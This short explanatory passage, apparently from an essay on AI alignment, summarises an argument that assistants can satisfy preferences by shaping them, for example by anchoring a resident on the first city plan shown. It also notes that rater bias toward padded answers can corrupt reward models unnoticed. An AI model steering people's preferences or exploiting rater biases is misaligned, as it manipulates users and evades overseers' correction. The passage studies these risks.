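*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system that only tries to satisfy expressed preferences may satisfy them by shaping them. For example, if an assistant shows a resident a finished plan for a city, the resident may come to like it because it was the first one they saw. Their approval would then partly result from the assistant's choice of plan.

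Asking is still useful. A system that asks before it acts gives people a chance to prevent a mistake, and an imperfect human model does less harm when someone can correct the result. This protection works best for mistakes people can see. A diner who gets the wrong lunch will usually complain, but a rater who is drawn to padded answers will not object to padding, because the bias that distorted the reward model also affects the person meant to correct it.
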